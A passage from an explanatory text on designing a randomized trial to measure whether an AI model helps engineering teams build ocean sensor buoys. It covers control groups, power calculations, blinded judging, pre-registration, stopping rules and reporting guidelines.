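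Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers test every team's ability to diagnose faulty equipment and use AI. They then arrange the teams in sets of three with similar scores, each from a different office so that they are less likely to share advice. A lottery sends one team from each set to each of these groups:

- Usual tools, including web search with its AI summaries, which the firm's staff already see.
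- Usual tools and a fixed literature review, which shows how much of the benefit comes from access to the literature.
- Usual tools and the model, but not the review.

All teams have the same budget, workshop time and deadline. Each set launches its buoys on the same day at the same site, so the weather affects all three groups equally. Researchers also ask the model to design several buoys without human help, which costs little and provides an AI-alone comparison for the design stage.

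The primary outcome is the number of weeks of usable readings, counted from the buoy's data. A team that gives up before launch scores zero and stays in the comparison. Researchers also record how many hours each team works and whether it finishes its design on time, passes a pressure test and passes a three-week harbour test. These measures help explain the main result but can't replace it. At the end, everyone diagnoses a faulty sensor without AI, because a team that gains four weeks of readings may still have become worse at repairs.

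Each team logs its plans, the advice it receives, the changes it makes and the results of its tests. Software records the model's version, its settings and how often the teams use it. Control teams can admit to using other AI models without penalty. Even if they do, the main analysis keeps every team in the group the lottery assigned it to.

Only the designs need human judges. Someone outside the judging panel removes names and other identifying details, mixes in the designs the model produced alone, and puts them all in random order. Two engineers with no other role in the study practise on designs from a pilot, then score each design. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests setting a minimum for agreement between judges, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two reviewers of the Spanish-plume syntheses would probably have needed more practice to reach 0.70.

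#### How many teams the plan needs

The number of teams a trial needs depends on how far the true gain is from the threshold it is tested against. Suppose results vary between teams with a standard deviation of six weeks and the true gain is four weeks. By the usual power calculation, the trial needs about 35 teams per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain is above zero. To have the same chance of showing that the gain is above two weeks, it needs about 141 per group, because the true gain is half as far from two weeks as from zero, and halving the distance quadruples the number of teams.

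Adjusting for teams' scores on the test before the lottery can reduce this number. If the scores correlate with later results at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, so about 90 teams per group are enough, which is still 270 teams and 1,080 people in total. The interval would extend about 1.4 weeks either side of the estimate, too wide to detect a one-week difference between the model and the literature review.

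If the true gain is very close to two weeks, no affordable trial will show whether it is above or below two weeks. But the firm then loses little by choosing wrongly, because the benefit and the cost are almost equal.

Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false findings or missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false findings could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 but want at least a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect, because overlooking a danger is worse than a false alarm. Either change would raise the number of teams per group from 90 to about 150. A firm that can cancel its licences needs neither change, but a developer worried about catastrophic misuse should prefer the 95% chance of detection.

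#### Forecasts and stopping rules

Before the lottery, researchers register the plan on a public website that records the date. They also collect forecasts from AI researchers, experienced buoy engineers and the participants. Each person predicts the average result for each group and the probability that the gain from using the model exceeds two weeks. If some experts expect the control teams to collect three weeks of readings and others expect 20, the task might be much too hard or too easy, so the researchers should run a larger pilot before paying for the full trial.

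The plan also includes rules for pausing or stopping the study. Researchers could pause recruitment if more than 20% of control teams use the model, or if the share of teams giving up differs between groups by more than 15 percentage points. They should stop the work immediately if a buoy design endangers people. If the developer withdraws the model, the researchers should start no new sets and should analyse the affected sets both separately and together with the others.

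Researchers should not stop the trial just because an early result looks good. If they test the results at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions and stop at the first significant one, they have about a 14% chance of a false positive when the model has no effect. Under this plan, they therefore analyze the primary outcome only once, after the last buoy has finished its 26 weeks.

### What to report and what to keep on a small budget

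*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines and a template for stating a result. If the buoy trial succeeded, the report's main claim could read: "Among four-person teams new to ocean sensors, assignment to this version of the model increased usable readings by an estimated 4.0 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 5.4), compared with usual tools, over one project." The report would add that claims about other models, users and projects need more evidence.

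The guidelines also ask researchers to report:

- The exact model version, its settings and the prompts the researchers supplied.
- What the control group could use, and how closely each group followed its instructions.
- How many people the researchers screened, enrolled, excluded and analysed, with reasons for exclusions.
- Results in the original units with confidence intervals and exact p-values, and any harms in each group.
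- Every departure from the registered plan, and whether other reasonable analyses give a similar answer.
- Funding and any support from the company whose model is under test.

Researchers should share their data and code where they can, and ideally have someone independent check them. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies of AI. They are meant to be adopted together, because following one well cannot make up for neglecting another. For example, registering a plan gives little protection if the researchers then leave out unfavourable outcomes.

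A small team can't follow all 33, so it should ask a narrower question and keep the parts that make its answer trustworthy. These are random assignment, a control group whose tools are clearly stated, one primary outcome, a smallest effect that matters, judges who don't know which participants had AI, and a full report of dropouts and departures from the plan. Most of these cost little, and registration can be free. The team can skip the literature-review group, comparisons between types of user, and the six months at sea.

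Shrinking the full buoy trial to 15 teams per group would be a poor use of money. The interval would extend about 3.5 weeks either side of the estimate, so a measured gain of four weeks would still leave the firm undecided. The same budget might pay for 60 engineers to diagnose two faulty sensors each, one with the model and one without, in random order. That trial could show clearly whether the model helps with fault-finding, but the firm would still not know whether it helps teams keep a buoy working for 26 weeks.
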